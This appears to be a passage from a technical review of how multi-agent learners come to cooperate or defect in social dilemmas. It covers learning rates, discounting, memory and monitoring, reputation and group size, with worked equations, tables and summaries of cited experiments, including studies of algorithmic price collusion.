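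Learning-aware agents' results depend on how fast they assume their partner learns. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents almost always cooperated when each assumed the other's learning rate was about three times its true value. When the assumed rate was far too low, they behaved like naive learners and defected.

### Experiments with unequal learners

In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) paired two algorithms, one of which learned about half as fast as the other in games with two actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, every pairing of the two algorithms had an average payoff of 0.11 per player, close to the 0.1 for mutual defection. Both algorithms learned to defect within the first 100 of 1,000 rounds.

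Speed did matter in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The faster algorithm averaged 0.70 and the slower one 0.36. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to match, the averages were almost equal. The faster algorithm settled on its preferred choice while the slower one was still choosing almost at random, so the slower one had to adapt. The same kind of race occurs in Chicken when both agents start at 60%.

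Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, varied how quickly exploration faded in one of two Q-learning sellers. The seller that explored longer earned more in the end, because it could keep learning after its rival had settled and then exploit the rival's fixed behaviour. Settling first also commits a seller to a price, which hurts it if its rival can profitably undercut that price.

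The timing of updates can also matter. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices colluded less when they changed their prices at different times. When they never changed prices at the same time, the results were close to competitive. This fits the previous section, where cooperation in one-round games depended on both agents switching actions together.

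In models of evolution, too, adapting faster helps in some cases and hurts in others. Damore and Gore, in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, find that a host that evolves much more slowly than its symbionts in effect moves first. This helps the host when the relationship benefits both sides and harms it when they are antagonists. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, show that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the larger share of a common benefit from the slower species to the faster one, or the reverse.

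*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) tested unequal learning rates for deep networks on 12 tasks. One agent at a time learned at a different rate from the rest, and the agents took turns in that role. This was meant to give each agent a steadier environment to learn in. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.60 for independent PPO and from 0.36 to 0.40 for independent Q-learning. Unequal rates add settings to tune, which could explain part of the gain. But when each method had 50 tuning trials, Q-learning with unequal rates still did better on 7 of 10 tasks.

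Nekoei and colleagues used tasks in which agents work towards a common reward, so their experiments cannot show who would be exploited. A steadier environment would not by itself prevent defection. In the one-round donation game, for example, two agents that take turns finding their best responses reach mutual defection after one turn each.

### A population with mixed learning rates

Unequal rates can produce cooperation in a large population that plays repeated games. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each updating on its average payoff against the whole population. The benefit was 1 and the cost 1/2, so cooperating raised a learner's payoff only against a partner whose degree of reciprocity was above 1/2. Starting values of p and q were uniformly random between 0.001 and 0.999.

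Every agent in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while rates in the other ranged uniformly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average. The first population ended at always-defect, as described earlier. The second ended close to generous tit-for-tat, with p near 1 and q near 1/2, and earned almost the full-cooperation payoff.

At first, the gradient lowers both p and q for every agent. At p = q = 0.5, both gradient components are −0.25, so the first update lowers each probability by almost 0.1 for the fastest learner but only 0.0025 for the slowest. The fast learners soon approach always-defect. Most partners then hardly ever cooperate, so an agent's p hardly affects its payoff. Against a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore lose their forgiveness (q) but keep most of their reciprocity (p).

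Eventually the population reaches the unforgiving stage, where every agent's q is at its minimum and the outcome depends on how p varies across the population. At this point, the mixed-rate population has more defectors and a lower average p than the uniform one, but its most reciprocal agents have a higher p.

Highly reciprocal agents have a large influence on one another. If an agent has a degree of reciprocity of 0.9, one partner like itself pushes p upwards as strongly as about 42 always-defectors push it downwards, but if the agent always defects, that partner outweighs only one or two defectors. Two highly reciprocal agents respond to each other's cooperation over many rounds, so a small increase in p increases their rewards repeatedly.

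Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates after the first stage and confirmed that this stage is decisive. The mixed-rate population still reached generous tit-for-tat when they switched all its agents to the same, sufficiently low rate, and the uniform population still ended at always-defect when they switched its agents to mixed rates.

The most reciprocal agents move toward generous tit-for-tat first by becoming more forgiving, and the defectors follow later. By step 5,800, every agent has the maximum p, and q averages 0.41. Some agents then become so forgiving that others can gain by exploiting them. The rest of the population responds by forgiving less, and most exploiters return to the group. One agent is still away from the group when the simulation stops at step 25,000. A longer run with 125 representative agents moves steadily closer to generous tit-for-tat.

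### What is proved and what is simulated

The proofs apply to a population in the unforgiving stage, with any mix of positive learning rates. An agent with degree of reciprocity s has the score (s − ½)(1 + s), which is negative when s is below the threshold of ½. If the average score is positive and q stays at its minimum, every agent reaches tit-for-tat.

The condition for always-defect is stricter. It divides the score of each agent above the threshold by (1 − 0.998s)², which gives that agent the greatest influence it could have on anyone. If the average score is still negative, the whole population ends at always-defect.

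A wide range of populations meets neither condition. Suppose some agents have s = 0.9 and the rest always defect. The first condition holds if the reciprocal agents make up more than about 40% of the population, and the second if they make up less than about 0.7%. Both simulated populations met neither condition when they entered the unforgiving stage. The uniform population met the condition for always-defect by step 1,900, so its outcome is proved from that step on. The mixed-rate population left this stage before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the evidence for its cooperation comes from simulation.

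A further theorem shows that when every agent has the maximum p, generous tit-for-tat is the only strategy that gives no agent a reason to change q. A uniform-rate population can't always return to it after a disturbance, as explained earlier. In 500 tests with each kind of population, Wolfe and Plotkin moved a random share of 250 agents slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. Every agent in the mixed-rate populations returned to the maximum p in every test, while no agent in the uniform-rate populations ever did.

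They also varied the population size, the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates. A wider spread allowed cooperation at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, but at some ratios no spread was enough to produce it. Results were mixed in groups of 10, but in groups of 1,000 almost every run with the same settings ended the same way.

A population with a uniform learning rate also came close to generous tit-for-tat when each update included a little random noise. But noise did not help isolated pairs. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240.

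The model is much simpler than deep reinforcement learning. Its agents follow exact gradients averaged over every opponent, whereas real learners estimate theirs from limited play. The model's strategies have only two parameters and do not depend on the agent's own last move, which rules out some ways of exploiting a partner.

The starting population may matter most for neural networks, which Wolfe and Plotkin did not test. Slow learners can preserve reciprocity only if some agents start with it, as they do when p and q are uniformly random. New networks usually start with p and q almost equal, so slow learners would have very little reciprocity to preserve.

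## Discount factors and how far ahead the agents look

The discount factor γ sets how much weight an agent puts on the next round. If γ is too low, the agent has no reason to cooperate, even with a perfectly reciprocal partner. Researchers often choose γ to keep training stable, but it also determines whether cooperation can be an equilibrium.

### How patient the agents must be

Two grim-trigger players in the running example have reason to keep cooperating if γ is above 1/3, as the opening section showed. In general, the threshold is c/b.

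Win-stay lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round. The defector gets b now and 0 in the next round, and then both players cooperate again. Only the first two rounds differ, so cooperating is better when

(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/(b − c)

This threshold is 1/2 in the running example. The milder punishment requires more patience because a defector loses one round of cooperation instead of every later round. If b is at most 2c, no γ is high enough. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners played such a game, with b equal to 2c.

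Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium at any level of patience, and a formula makes the earlier explanation exact. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating costs c now and brings b in the next round, whatever happened before. If the agent goes on playing tit-for-tat itself, the same exchange recurs every second round. The total advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore

(γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

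Geng and colleagues show that this advantage is the same after all four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium only if the advantage is positive after the partner cooperated and negative after the partner defected. In the running example, the advantage is always positive if γ is above 1/3 and always negative if γ is below 1/3.

Too much patience can also undermine grim trigger once agents explore, as explained earlier. In the running example with ε = 0.05, the upper limit on γ is about 0.98, so the common setting of 0.99 is too high. Win-stay lose-shift has no upper limit on γ.

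### From rounds to time steps

In a matrix game, each round is one time step. In a grid-world, agents may take dozens of steps between encounters, and γ applies at every step. A response that comes k steps later has a weight of γᵏ, and this weight must exceed the threshold.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead an agent looks, and is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Retaliation 100 steps later has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is enough to make grim trigger an equilibrium but too little for win-stay lose-shift. The table shows the longest gap between encounters at which each strategy is still an equilibrium, if every encounter has the running example's payoffs and the agents do not explore.

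| γ per step | Effective horizon | Longest gap, grim trigger | Longest gap, win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 109 steps | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,098 steps | 692 steps |

The agents may also never meet again. If they do so with probability q, the weight of the next encounter is also multiplied by q. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (2026) uses γq as the effective discount of a relationship and gives the grim-trigger threshold for general payoffs as (T − R)/(T − P). With 50 steps between encounters and γ = 0.99, the next encounter has a weight of 0.61. An 80% chance of meeting again reduces it to 0.48, just below the threshold for win-stay lose-shift.

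### How much of the horizon a learner can use

These thresholds assume that agents estimate their future rewards correctly, which is hard over 100 steps. Q-learning bootstraps, meaning it uses one estimate to update another, so information about a retaliation moves back only one step per update. An agent that updates in the order it plays must go through the whole sequence about 100 times before a retaliation affects its estimate for a defection 100 steps earlier. Its partner's policy may have changed by then.

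Bootstrapping can also completely fail to link a defection to the retaliation that follows. Suppose an agent defects, and its partner goes out of view for 20 steps before returning to retaliate. If the agent has no memory, its next observation is the same as if it had cooperated. The bootstrapped value is then the same for both actions, so defecting looks better by its immediate gain of 1. Raising γ does not help, because it changes both actions' estimated values by the same amount.

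An n-step return adds up n actual rewards before it uses an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(oₙ)

If n is larger than the delay, the sum includes the retaliation directly, even if no observation in between indicated it. But the sum is noisier because it also includes the results of everything else the agents did during those steps.

Proximal policy optimisation usually blends returns of different lengths, using a second parameter λ that is often 0.95. An unexpected reward k steps later then has a direct weight of (γλ)ᵏ. At 100 steps and γ = 0.99, this weight is about 0.002, compared with 0.37 from discounting by γ alone. The rest of the reward's influence has to come through the agent's value estimates.

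A high γ also makes the two actions harder to tell apart. When two win-stay lose-shift players cooperate at γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and beats defecting by 0.8, or 4% of its value. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 200 and beats defecting by 0.98, or about 0.5%. A network whose errors grow with the size of the values could easily rank the actions wrongly. Mutual defection avoids this problem because its values are close to 0 and the gap between the two actions is still 1.

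Episode length strictly limits how far ahead an agent can look, because the agent receives no rewards after the episode ends. The small version of Cleanup in *After Cooperation Is Learned* lasts 64 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.53 at the start, so episode length limits the horizon more than discounting does. A retaliation that takes 100 steps would never happen in this game, but in a 1,000-step episode it could deter defection in all but the last 100 steps.

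*Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* shows a similar end effect in a model of people who share a resource. When they ignored the future, the resource collapsed early. A higher discount factor slowed or even reversed overuse, but cooperation still eroded towards the end, when no future harvest was left to protect.

The end effect also depends on how the program handles a time limit. If it bootstraps from the last observation, agents learn as though the game continued, but if it sets all later value to zero, they learn that the game ends.

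### When the environment does the punishing

Defecting can reduce an agent's future rewards by changing the state of the game, as well as by provoking a partner's retaliation. In Geng and colleagues' two-state game, described in the section on exploration, mutual cooperation leads to the healthy state, where the benefit of cooperation is b_A, and any defection leads to the degraded state, where the benefit is b_B. Agents see the state but not what their partner did.

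If both agents cooperate in both states, an agent that defects once saves c. In the next round it receives b_B instead of b_A, and then the environment recovers. Cooperating is therefore better when

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

In the running example, the benefit is 3 in the healthy state and 1.5 in the degraded one, which gives a threshold discount factor of 2/3. Only the difference between the benefits matters, so if defection barely harms the environment, agents must be very patient to cooperate, however valuable cooperation is.

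Unlike in the repeated donation game, unconditional cooperation can be an equilibrium here, because an agent's defection damages the environment even if its partner always cooperates. A second equilibrium, in which agents cooperate only in the healthy state, requires γ > c/b_A. It works like grim trigger and is similarly fragile when agents explore.

Geng and colleagues tested the game with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, for which the first threshold is 1/3. Agents that started out as defectors consistently learned to cooperate in both states. These runs used γ = 0.999, so they show that very patient learners can reach the equilibrium but do not test where the threshold lies.

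Environmental punishment deters an agent less when other agents bear most of the damage. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes this problem in Harvest, where an agent keeps the whole benefit of an apple but the slower regrowth affects everyone. Even a patient agent may therefore take too many apples.

### Collective action under the risk of collapse

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studied a harsher case, in which defection risks a long-lasting collapse. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) works through a version with two agents who ignore past behaviour and so cannot reciprocate.

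Each agent can contribute 5 to a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.2 and then split equally. A contributor gets back 3 from its own contribution, so cooperating lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other agent's by 3. Each defector adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of collapse. After a collapse, both agents receive a payoff of m every year, whatever they do, until the environment recovers, which takes 10,000 years on average.

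The table applies Barfuss's formulas to three discount factors. Cooperating is the better reply only if m is below the value listed for that discount factor.

| γ per year | If the other agent cooperates | If the other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −8.9 | −13.7 |
| 0.97 | −5.0 | −9.8 |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | −5.9 |

When m = −7, defecting is always better at γ = 0.95, as in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. At γ = 0.97, cooperating is better only if the other agent also cooperates, as in a stag hunt. At γ = 0.99, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, and the dilemma disappears. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues call these three cases tragedy, coordination and comedy.

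If the collapse is too mild, the third case cannot arise, however patient the agents are. Suppose the other agent always defects. An agent that also defects can expect about 50 years at a payoff of 0 before the collapse. If it cooperates, it can expect about 100 years at −2. Even an extremely patient agent does better by cooperating only if m is below about −4. With m = −3, mutual defection is an equilibrium at every γ.

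Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, studied learning in this game with m set to −5, collapse ten times as likely and an average recovery of 100 steps. Their learning equations average out all random variation. From 250 random starting points for each γ, the agents always ended at full defection when γ was below 0.7 and at full cooperation when it was above 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on the starting point, and cooperation's basin of attraction grew as γ rose. At γ around 0.75, learning took about ten times as long as at high γ, so a run that stops early could give a misleading result.

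The outcome also depended on earlier values of γ. When γ rose slowly during learning, agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83, but when it fell again, they kept cooperating until about 0.7. Training at a high γ first could therefore lead agents to a cooperative equilibrium they would not have reached from defection at the final γ. This is less certain to work with deep networks, because sampling noise and exploration could push the agents out of that equilibrium.

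### Other experiments that vary patience

*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) studied Q-learners that receive feedback through reputations. Cooperation increased markedly with the discount factor γ when the learning rate was fixed at 0.1, but decreased with the learning rate when γ was fixed at 0.9. The second result is consistent with the difficulty of learning from delayed rewards, since fast updates let recent payoffs overwrite what the agent has learned about slower effects.

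*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested language models in a donation game with no fixed end, in which agents could gossip about one another. Most models cooperated more as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially models built for reasoning. The models were given γ as part of the game and were not trained with it. The result therefore shows that many models can take a stated discount factor into account, but it provides little evidence about whether a learner with the same γ would discover the value of cooperating from its own rewards.

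A fair test of how γ affects cooperation between deep networks would have to separate its effect on incentives from its effect on the ability to learn. A low γ can stop agents from learning any task with delayed rewards, including how to cooperate, and a high γ can make training unstable. Training one agent against a fixed reciprocal partner at each γ would show whether it can learn to cooperate when cooperation yields the higher return.

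### When patience favours defection

In all these games, defecting pays at once and its costs come later. Patience has the opposite effect when defection is an investment. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to fire at a rival, which freezes the rival for five steps and lets the agent collect an extra 0.4 apples in each of them. Firing is worthwhile when

0.4(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) > 1

An attack gains an agent more than the one apple it gives up only if γ is above about 0.78. The gain is 0.39 apples at γ = 0.5 and 1.94 at γ = 0.99. Leibo and colleagues found such an effect in Gathering, where agents with a higher γ fired at each other more often.

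Raising γ can also make an attack worthwhile before γ is high enough for retaliation to deter it. At γ = 0.99, apples gained over the next five steps keep almost all of their value, but retaliation 150 steps later has a weight of only 0.22.

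## What agents can see and remember of each other's behaviour

Retaliation can deter an agent, however patient, only if its partner notices a defection and remembers it long enough to respond. The choice of network and observations often determines, before training starts, whether the partner can do this.

### Why a policy without memory cannot retaliate

Suppose agent 2's policy in the repeated donation game takes no input from earlier rounds. Agent 2 then cooperates with the same probability x₂ in every round, whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 does best by always defecting, just as in a single round. Agent 2's best response is to defect too. Cooperation is therefore impossible in equilibrium, at any discount factor, if even one agent has no memory.

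Grim trigger needs only one bit of memory, to record whether anyone has defected. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an experiment with a feedforward network, which has no memory, and a recurrent one compares two classes of policy as well as two learners. If only the recurrent agents cooperate, the reason may be that the feedforward agents could not express a conditional strategy.

A feedforward network can still reciprocate if its observation includes the last round's actions. In a grid-world, the scene may also show the effects of past actions, such as a dirty river. In the two-state game from the previous section, agents that observed only the state of the environment learned to cooperate.

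Memory also helps in tasks with no social element. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) includes a single-agent navigation task in which the agent has a limited view. Giving the agent either its last action or its last observation as extra information halved the gap between its best reward and that of an agent with a full view. A recurrent agent may therefore earn more in a social dilemma simply because it navigates better.

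A direct way to test whether agents reciprocate is to vary the partner. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) pairs trained recurrent agents with one policy that always cooperates and another that always defects, then compares how often the agents defect against each. If they defect equally often against both, they have memory but do not use it to reciprocate. Memory alone is not enough to produce reciprocity, since Foerster and colleagues' naive learners had recurrent networks and still took every coin.

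### Five steps from a defection to a response

In a matrix game, the program can simply give each player the other's last action. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out that tit-for-tat does not readily carry over to settings where cooperation is spread over time and space. A grid-world agent has to get through five steps, and each can fail:

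1. **See the act.** Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested agents with a window of 15 × 15 cells. It covers at most half of their Cleanup map and 37% of their Harvest map.
2. **Recognise it as defection.** A single action rarely settles this. Eating an apple in Harvest does lasting harm only if too few others remain nearby, and an agent away from the river in Cleanup may be free-riding or may have just finished cleaning.
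3. **Attribute it to an agent.** If agents look alike, an observer cannot match an act to an individual it meets later. A bare patch of ground does not show who stripped it.
4. **Remember it.** When the harm appears long after the act, the network must have stored the act before there was any sign that it mattered.
5. **Meet that agent again**, in a situation where a response affects its reward.

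Suppose each of the five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The agent copies its partner's last move if all five work and cooperates otherwise. Its degree of reciprocity is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, just below the threshold of 1/3. Cooperation is therefore not worthwhile for its partner, even without discounting. Punishing cooperation by mistake would lower the figure further, because the degree of reciprocity is the share of defections the agent punishes minus the share of cooperative acts it punishes.

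Agents can fail to distinguish stable cooperation from a temporary fluctuation even when they can see every action. Weng and Lee note that four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but only a temporary fluctuation later. The agents' observations did not include the stage of training.

Agents that cannot tell who defected can still punish everyone. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, describes players who meet a random, anonymous partner in each round. They cooperate until they see one defection, then defect against everyone permanently. Defection spreads through the group and eventually reaches the player who started it, so sufficiently patient players have a reason not to defect first. But a patient player who has just seen a defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread, which makes the threat less credible. Among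 agents that explore, a single random defection would also cause cooperation to collapse across the group.

### Why agents must sometimes punish the innocent

Economists use the term "monitoring" for the information players get about each other's actions. Monitoring is perfect if everyone sees every action, public if everyone sees the same noisy signal, and private if each player sees a different signal.

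*Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022) presents a simple case based on a 1984 model by Green and Porter. Two firms set prices, and in some periods no customers come. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no customers or its rival undercut it. If both firms always kept their prices high, even after a million periods without a sale, either could undercut the other without retaliation. High prices can therefore last only if a period without sales sometimes starts a price war.

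The same reasoning applies to a donation game with a public signal. The signal is bad after any defection, but also after 10% of the rounds in which both players cooperate. If the players ignore bad signals, defecting always gains 1. Suppose instead that both defect for one round after each bad signal and then cooperate again. At γ = 0.9, a player who cooperates expects a total of about 18.3, compared with 17.9 for one who defects in the first round, so cooperation is an equilibrium. About one round in eleven is then a punishment round, although nobody defected before the bad signal and both players know it. They could use a shared random draw to ignore some bad signals, but they must punish at least 65% of them to keep cooperation an equilibrium.

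Wolitzky gives a general bound, which holds whenever every signal can also occur without a defection:

gain from defecting ≤ √( γ/(1 − γ) × detectability × payoff variance )

Detectability measures how much a defection changes the probabilities of the signals. The variance is of the player's own payoff over the course of play. If both players cooperated in every round, their payoffs would never vary and the right-hand side would be zero, so any gain from defecting would violate the bound. The payoffs therefore have to vary, which in the donation game means some rounds without mutual cooperation. Patience can make up for poor signals. At γ = 0.99, a signal one eleventh as informative gives the same bound as the original signal at γ = 0.9.

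Private signals can also prevent cooperation. Wolitzky analyses a two-round example whose first round has the same payoffs as the running example. In the second round, which stands for the rest of the relationship, the players can coordinate on a good or a bad outcome. If their signals err independently, both players defect in the first round of every equilibrium in which each has a single best choice. This is because a player who expects cooperation attributes a bad signal to error and learns nothing from it about what the partner saw. The player therefore ignores the signal, so the partner can defect without being punished. If the errors are strongly correlated, a player who sees a bad signal can infer that the partner probably saw one too, and both can switch to the bad outcome together. Agents with separate observation windows may be closer to the independent case.

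In other equilibria, each player randomises so that its partner is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Independent learners could easily drift away from these equilibria, as they can from generous tit-for-tat.

Learners can discover the punishments needed to sustain cooperation when agents rely on public signals. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning sellers in a market adapted from Green and Porter's model. The sellers learned to collude and to start price wars that were harshest at first and then faded. Both bad demand shocks and price cuts by a rival set off these wars. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* finds that collusion is more likely when algorithms can detect and react to a competitor's current price change.

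### When agents can see a partner's record

Reputation can replace personal memory. In one of Geng and colleagues' models, each agent carries a public label, good or bad, and plays a donation game with changing partners. Cooperating makes the label good and defecting makes it bad, a rule known as image scoring. An agent sees its partner's label with probability q and otherwise assumes the label is good. It cooperates with partners it believes are good and defects against the rest.

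An agent that cooperates pays c now. In the next round, its good label makes a difference only if the new partner sees it, and is then worth b. Cooperating is therefore better when

γq > c/b

In the running example with γ = 0.9, partners must see the label more than 37% of the time. At γ = 0.5 they must see it more than 67% of the time, and below γ = 1/3 even a label that everyone sees is not enough.

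In the simulations, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate with good partners, but Geng and colleagues had fixed the other half of the strategy, defecting against bad partners. Agents free to choose would have had a reason to help bad partners too, because image scoring gives a bad label to anyone who defects, even against a bad partner. Whenever helping good partners is worthwhile under this rule, helping bad ones is equally worthwhile. Richer rules avoid this by treating defection against a bad partner as justified. Geng and colleagues tested eight of these rules, and agents that started as defectors could learn the cooperative strategy that goes with each. If labels are almost always visible, these strategies are stable when γ > c/b.

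Agents in these models have little to work out, because the program identifies each defection, attributes it to the agent responsible and stores the result. So q is only the probability that another agent sees the record.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed an agent that never needs to see its partner act. In their game Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish are worth 1 to the agent on whose side they appear. If left alone, they swim across, mature and are then worth 3 to the other agent. Leaving a young fish is therefore a donation with b = 3 and c = 1, if the partner catches it.

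The researchers trained one pair of networks on individual reward and another on the sum of both rewards. The first pair learned to catch every fish, and the second learned to leave the young ones. The finished agent switches between these two policies, cooperating while its total reward is above a threshold and otherwise defecting. The threshold comes from simulated games and is slightly below what the agent would usually have earned by then with a cooperative partner. If the threshold is too high, the agent punishes partners who were merely unlucky, and if it is too low, the agent keeps cooperating with defectors.

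Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, under suitable conditions, this agent ends up cooperating with a cooperative partner. A partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more in the long run than under mutual defection. In Fishery, the agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

The method is less reliable when harm is rare and large. In one version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. In a risky version, the other player instead loses 20 with 10% probability, so the average loss is the same. The table compares the reward-based agent with the same researchers' earlier agent, which estimates how much its partner should gain from each of the partner's actions.

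| Agent | Game | Loss to a defector, compared with mutual defection | What its partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | Standard | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Reward-based | Risky | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Action-based | Standard | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Action-based | Risky | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a defector could exploit the reward-based agent for much of the 1,000 steps before the agent detected the defection from its losses. With more than two players, the agent would also be unable to tell from low rewards whom to punish.

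In Fishery, the running total of rewards was enough to support conditional cooperation, even though the networks had no memory of their own. But Peysakhovich and Lerer programmed the switch between policies, so their results don't show that an independent learner would discover how to use this information.

### Deep networks with a partial view

Mohamed and colleagues compared agents that see the whole map with agents that see only the 15 × 15 window in Cleanup and Harvest. Ordinary independent PPO agents rarely cleaned the river even when they could see the whole map. With the window and a recurrent network, the agents collected only three apples in Cleanup. This is weak evidence that memory doesn't help, because the researchers chose the training settings from just two trial runs and partly attribute the result to this.

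Memory had mixed effects on agents that also valued the others' success. In Cleanup, these agents collected about 1,280 apples with a feedforward network and the window, roughly as many as with a full view. They collected 1,725 with a recurrent network. In Harvest, they collected only 482 apples with a recurrent network, compared with 646 with a feedforward one, and doubling the recurrent version's training time barely changed its results.

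Agents that disliked being better or worse off than others failed most clearly. Each compared itself with another agent by estimating that agent's past rewards and future prospects. With the small window, the feedforward version collected nothing in Cleanup, although its estimates of past rewards were almost perfect. The estimates of future prospects caused the failure, because each agent was valuing views of parts of the map it had never learned to judge. Agents that received the others' true rewards failed in the same way. Recognising an event was therefore easier than judging what it would lead to. All these agents received the others' observations during training, so the experiment does not test whether a small window hides defection.

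### When less information helps

More information can show agents when to defect as well as who has defected. Ellison notes that cartels may sometimes prefer imperfect monitoring because it can also hide opportunities to cheat profitably. A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated far less when it could see 80 rounds of history than when it could see none.

Barfuss and Mann studied uncertainty about the game itself. Two learners without memory faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability, and each sometimes mistook one for the other. When neither made mistakes, they always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Occasional mistakes lowered their rewards, because they sometimes took the stag hunt for the prisoner's dilemma and defected. Above a critical error rate, cooperating in both games became a stable outcome, though some starting points still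 led to mutual defection.

The running example and a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 show why. Suppose the partner cooperates in both games. An agent that believes it is in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by defecting if it is right, but loses 2 if it is actually in the stag hunt. It therefore does better to cooperate if its belief is wrong more than a third of the time.

The benefit disappears if only one agent is uncertain. In Barfuss and Mann's model, the poorly informed agent learned to cooperate in both games, while the well-informed one exploited its partner by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average payoffs in the worked example, where an uninformed agent can only guess which game it is in and informed agents cooperate in the stag hunt.

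| | Other uninformed | Other informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Uninformed** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Informed** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which becoming informed is the defecting move. Each agent gains from better information whatever the other knows, but both are worse off when both have it than when neither does. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority may have to control the flow of information for uncertainty to sustain cooperation.

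## The number of agents

Most of the games discussed so far have two players. The standard game for larger groups is the public goods game, in which each of k players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r and split equally among all k players, including those who contributed nothing. With r = 3, each contribution produces 3 units for the group, but the contributor gets back only 3/k units.

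| Players | Contributor's own return | Own return ÷ fluctuation caused by others | Chance that nobody defects by accident in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.6% |

The third column assumes that the other players each contribute half the time at random, and the last assumes a 5% accident rate.

### Dilution and noise

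In a pair, an agent gets back more than it contributes, so there is no dilemma. In a group of four it loses 0.25 by contributing, and in a group of ten it loses 0.7. Splitting the return among more agents strengthens the incentive to defect, although each contribution is worth the same to the group as a whole.

A larger group also makes it harder for an agent to distinguish the effect of its own contribution from the effects of the others' choices. The others' choices make the agent's return fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1.5√(k − 1)/k, while its own contribution adds 3/k. The ratio of the agent's own effect to that standard deviation is 2/√(k − 1), which shrinks as the group grows.

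This noise does not stop agents from learning to defect. In a group of ten, keeping the unit raises an agent's reward by 0.7, while the others' choices make it fluctuate by 0.45. In a group of four, the figures are 0.25 and 0.65. The immediate gain from defecting is therefore easier to detect in the larger group. Benefits that reach the agent through other players, such as the chance that they will contribute more in later rounds, are harder to detect.

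Noise also hides defectors in large groups. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien point out in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* that an agent with one partner may be able to infer the partner's action from its own reward, but a defector in a larger group can go unnoticed. In a group of 100 with a 5% accident rate, about five players defect by accident in each round, so a sixth player's deliberate defection looks like another accident.

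### Accidents and anonymity

Suppose a group plays grim trigger, with everyone contributing until somebody defects. If each player defects by accident with probability e each round, cooperation in a group of n survives a round with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 5%, cooperation lasts about two and a half rounds on average in a group of ten and about ten rounds in a pair.

The group could tolerate a single defection and react only to two or more. In a group of ten, accidents would then end cooperation in about 9% of rounds instead of 40%. But tolerance weakens deterrence, because a deliberate defection would raise the chance of collapse by only 30 percentage points instead of 63.

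Players in a public goods game also cannot retaliate against only the defector. If one member of a group of ten withholds its contribution to punish a defector, the defector loses 0.3, less than half of the 0.7 it gained. The eight other members also lose 0.3 each, and they may mistake the punishment for a new defection.

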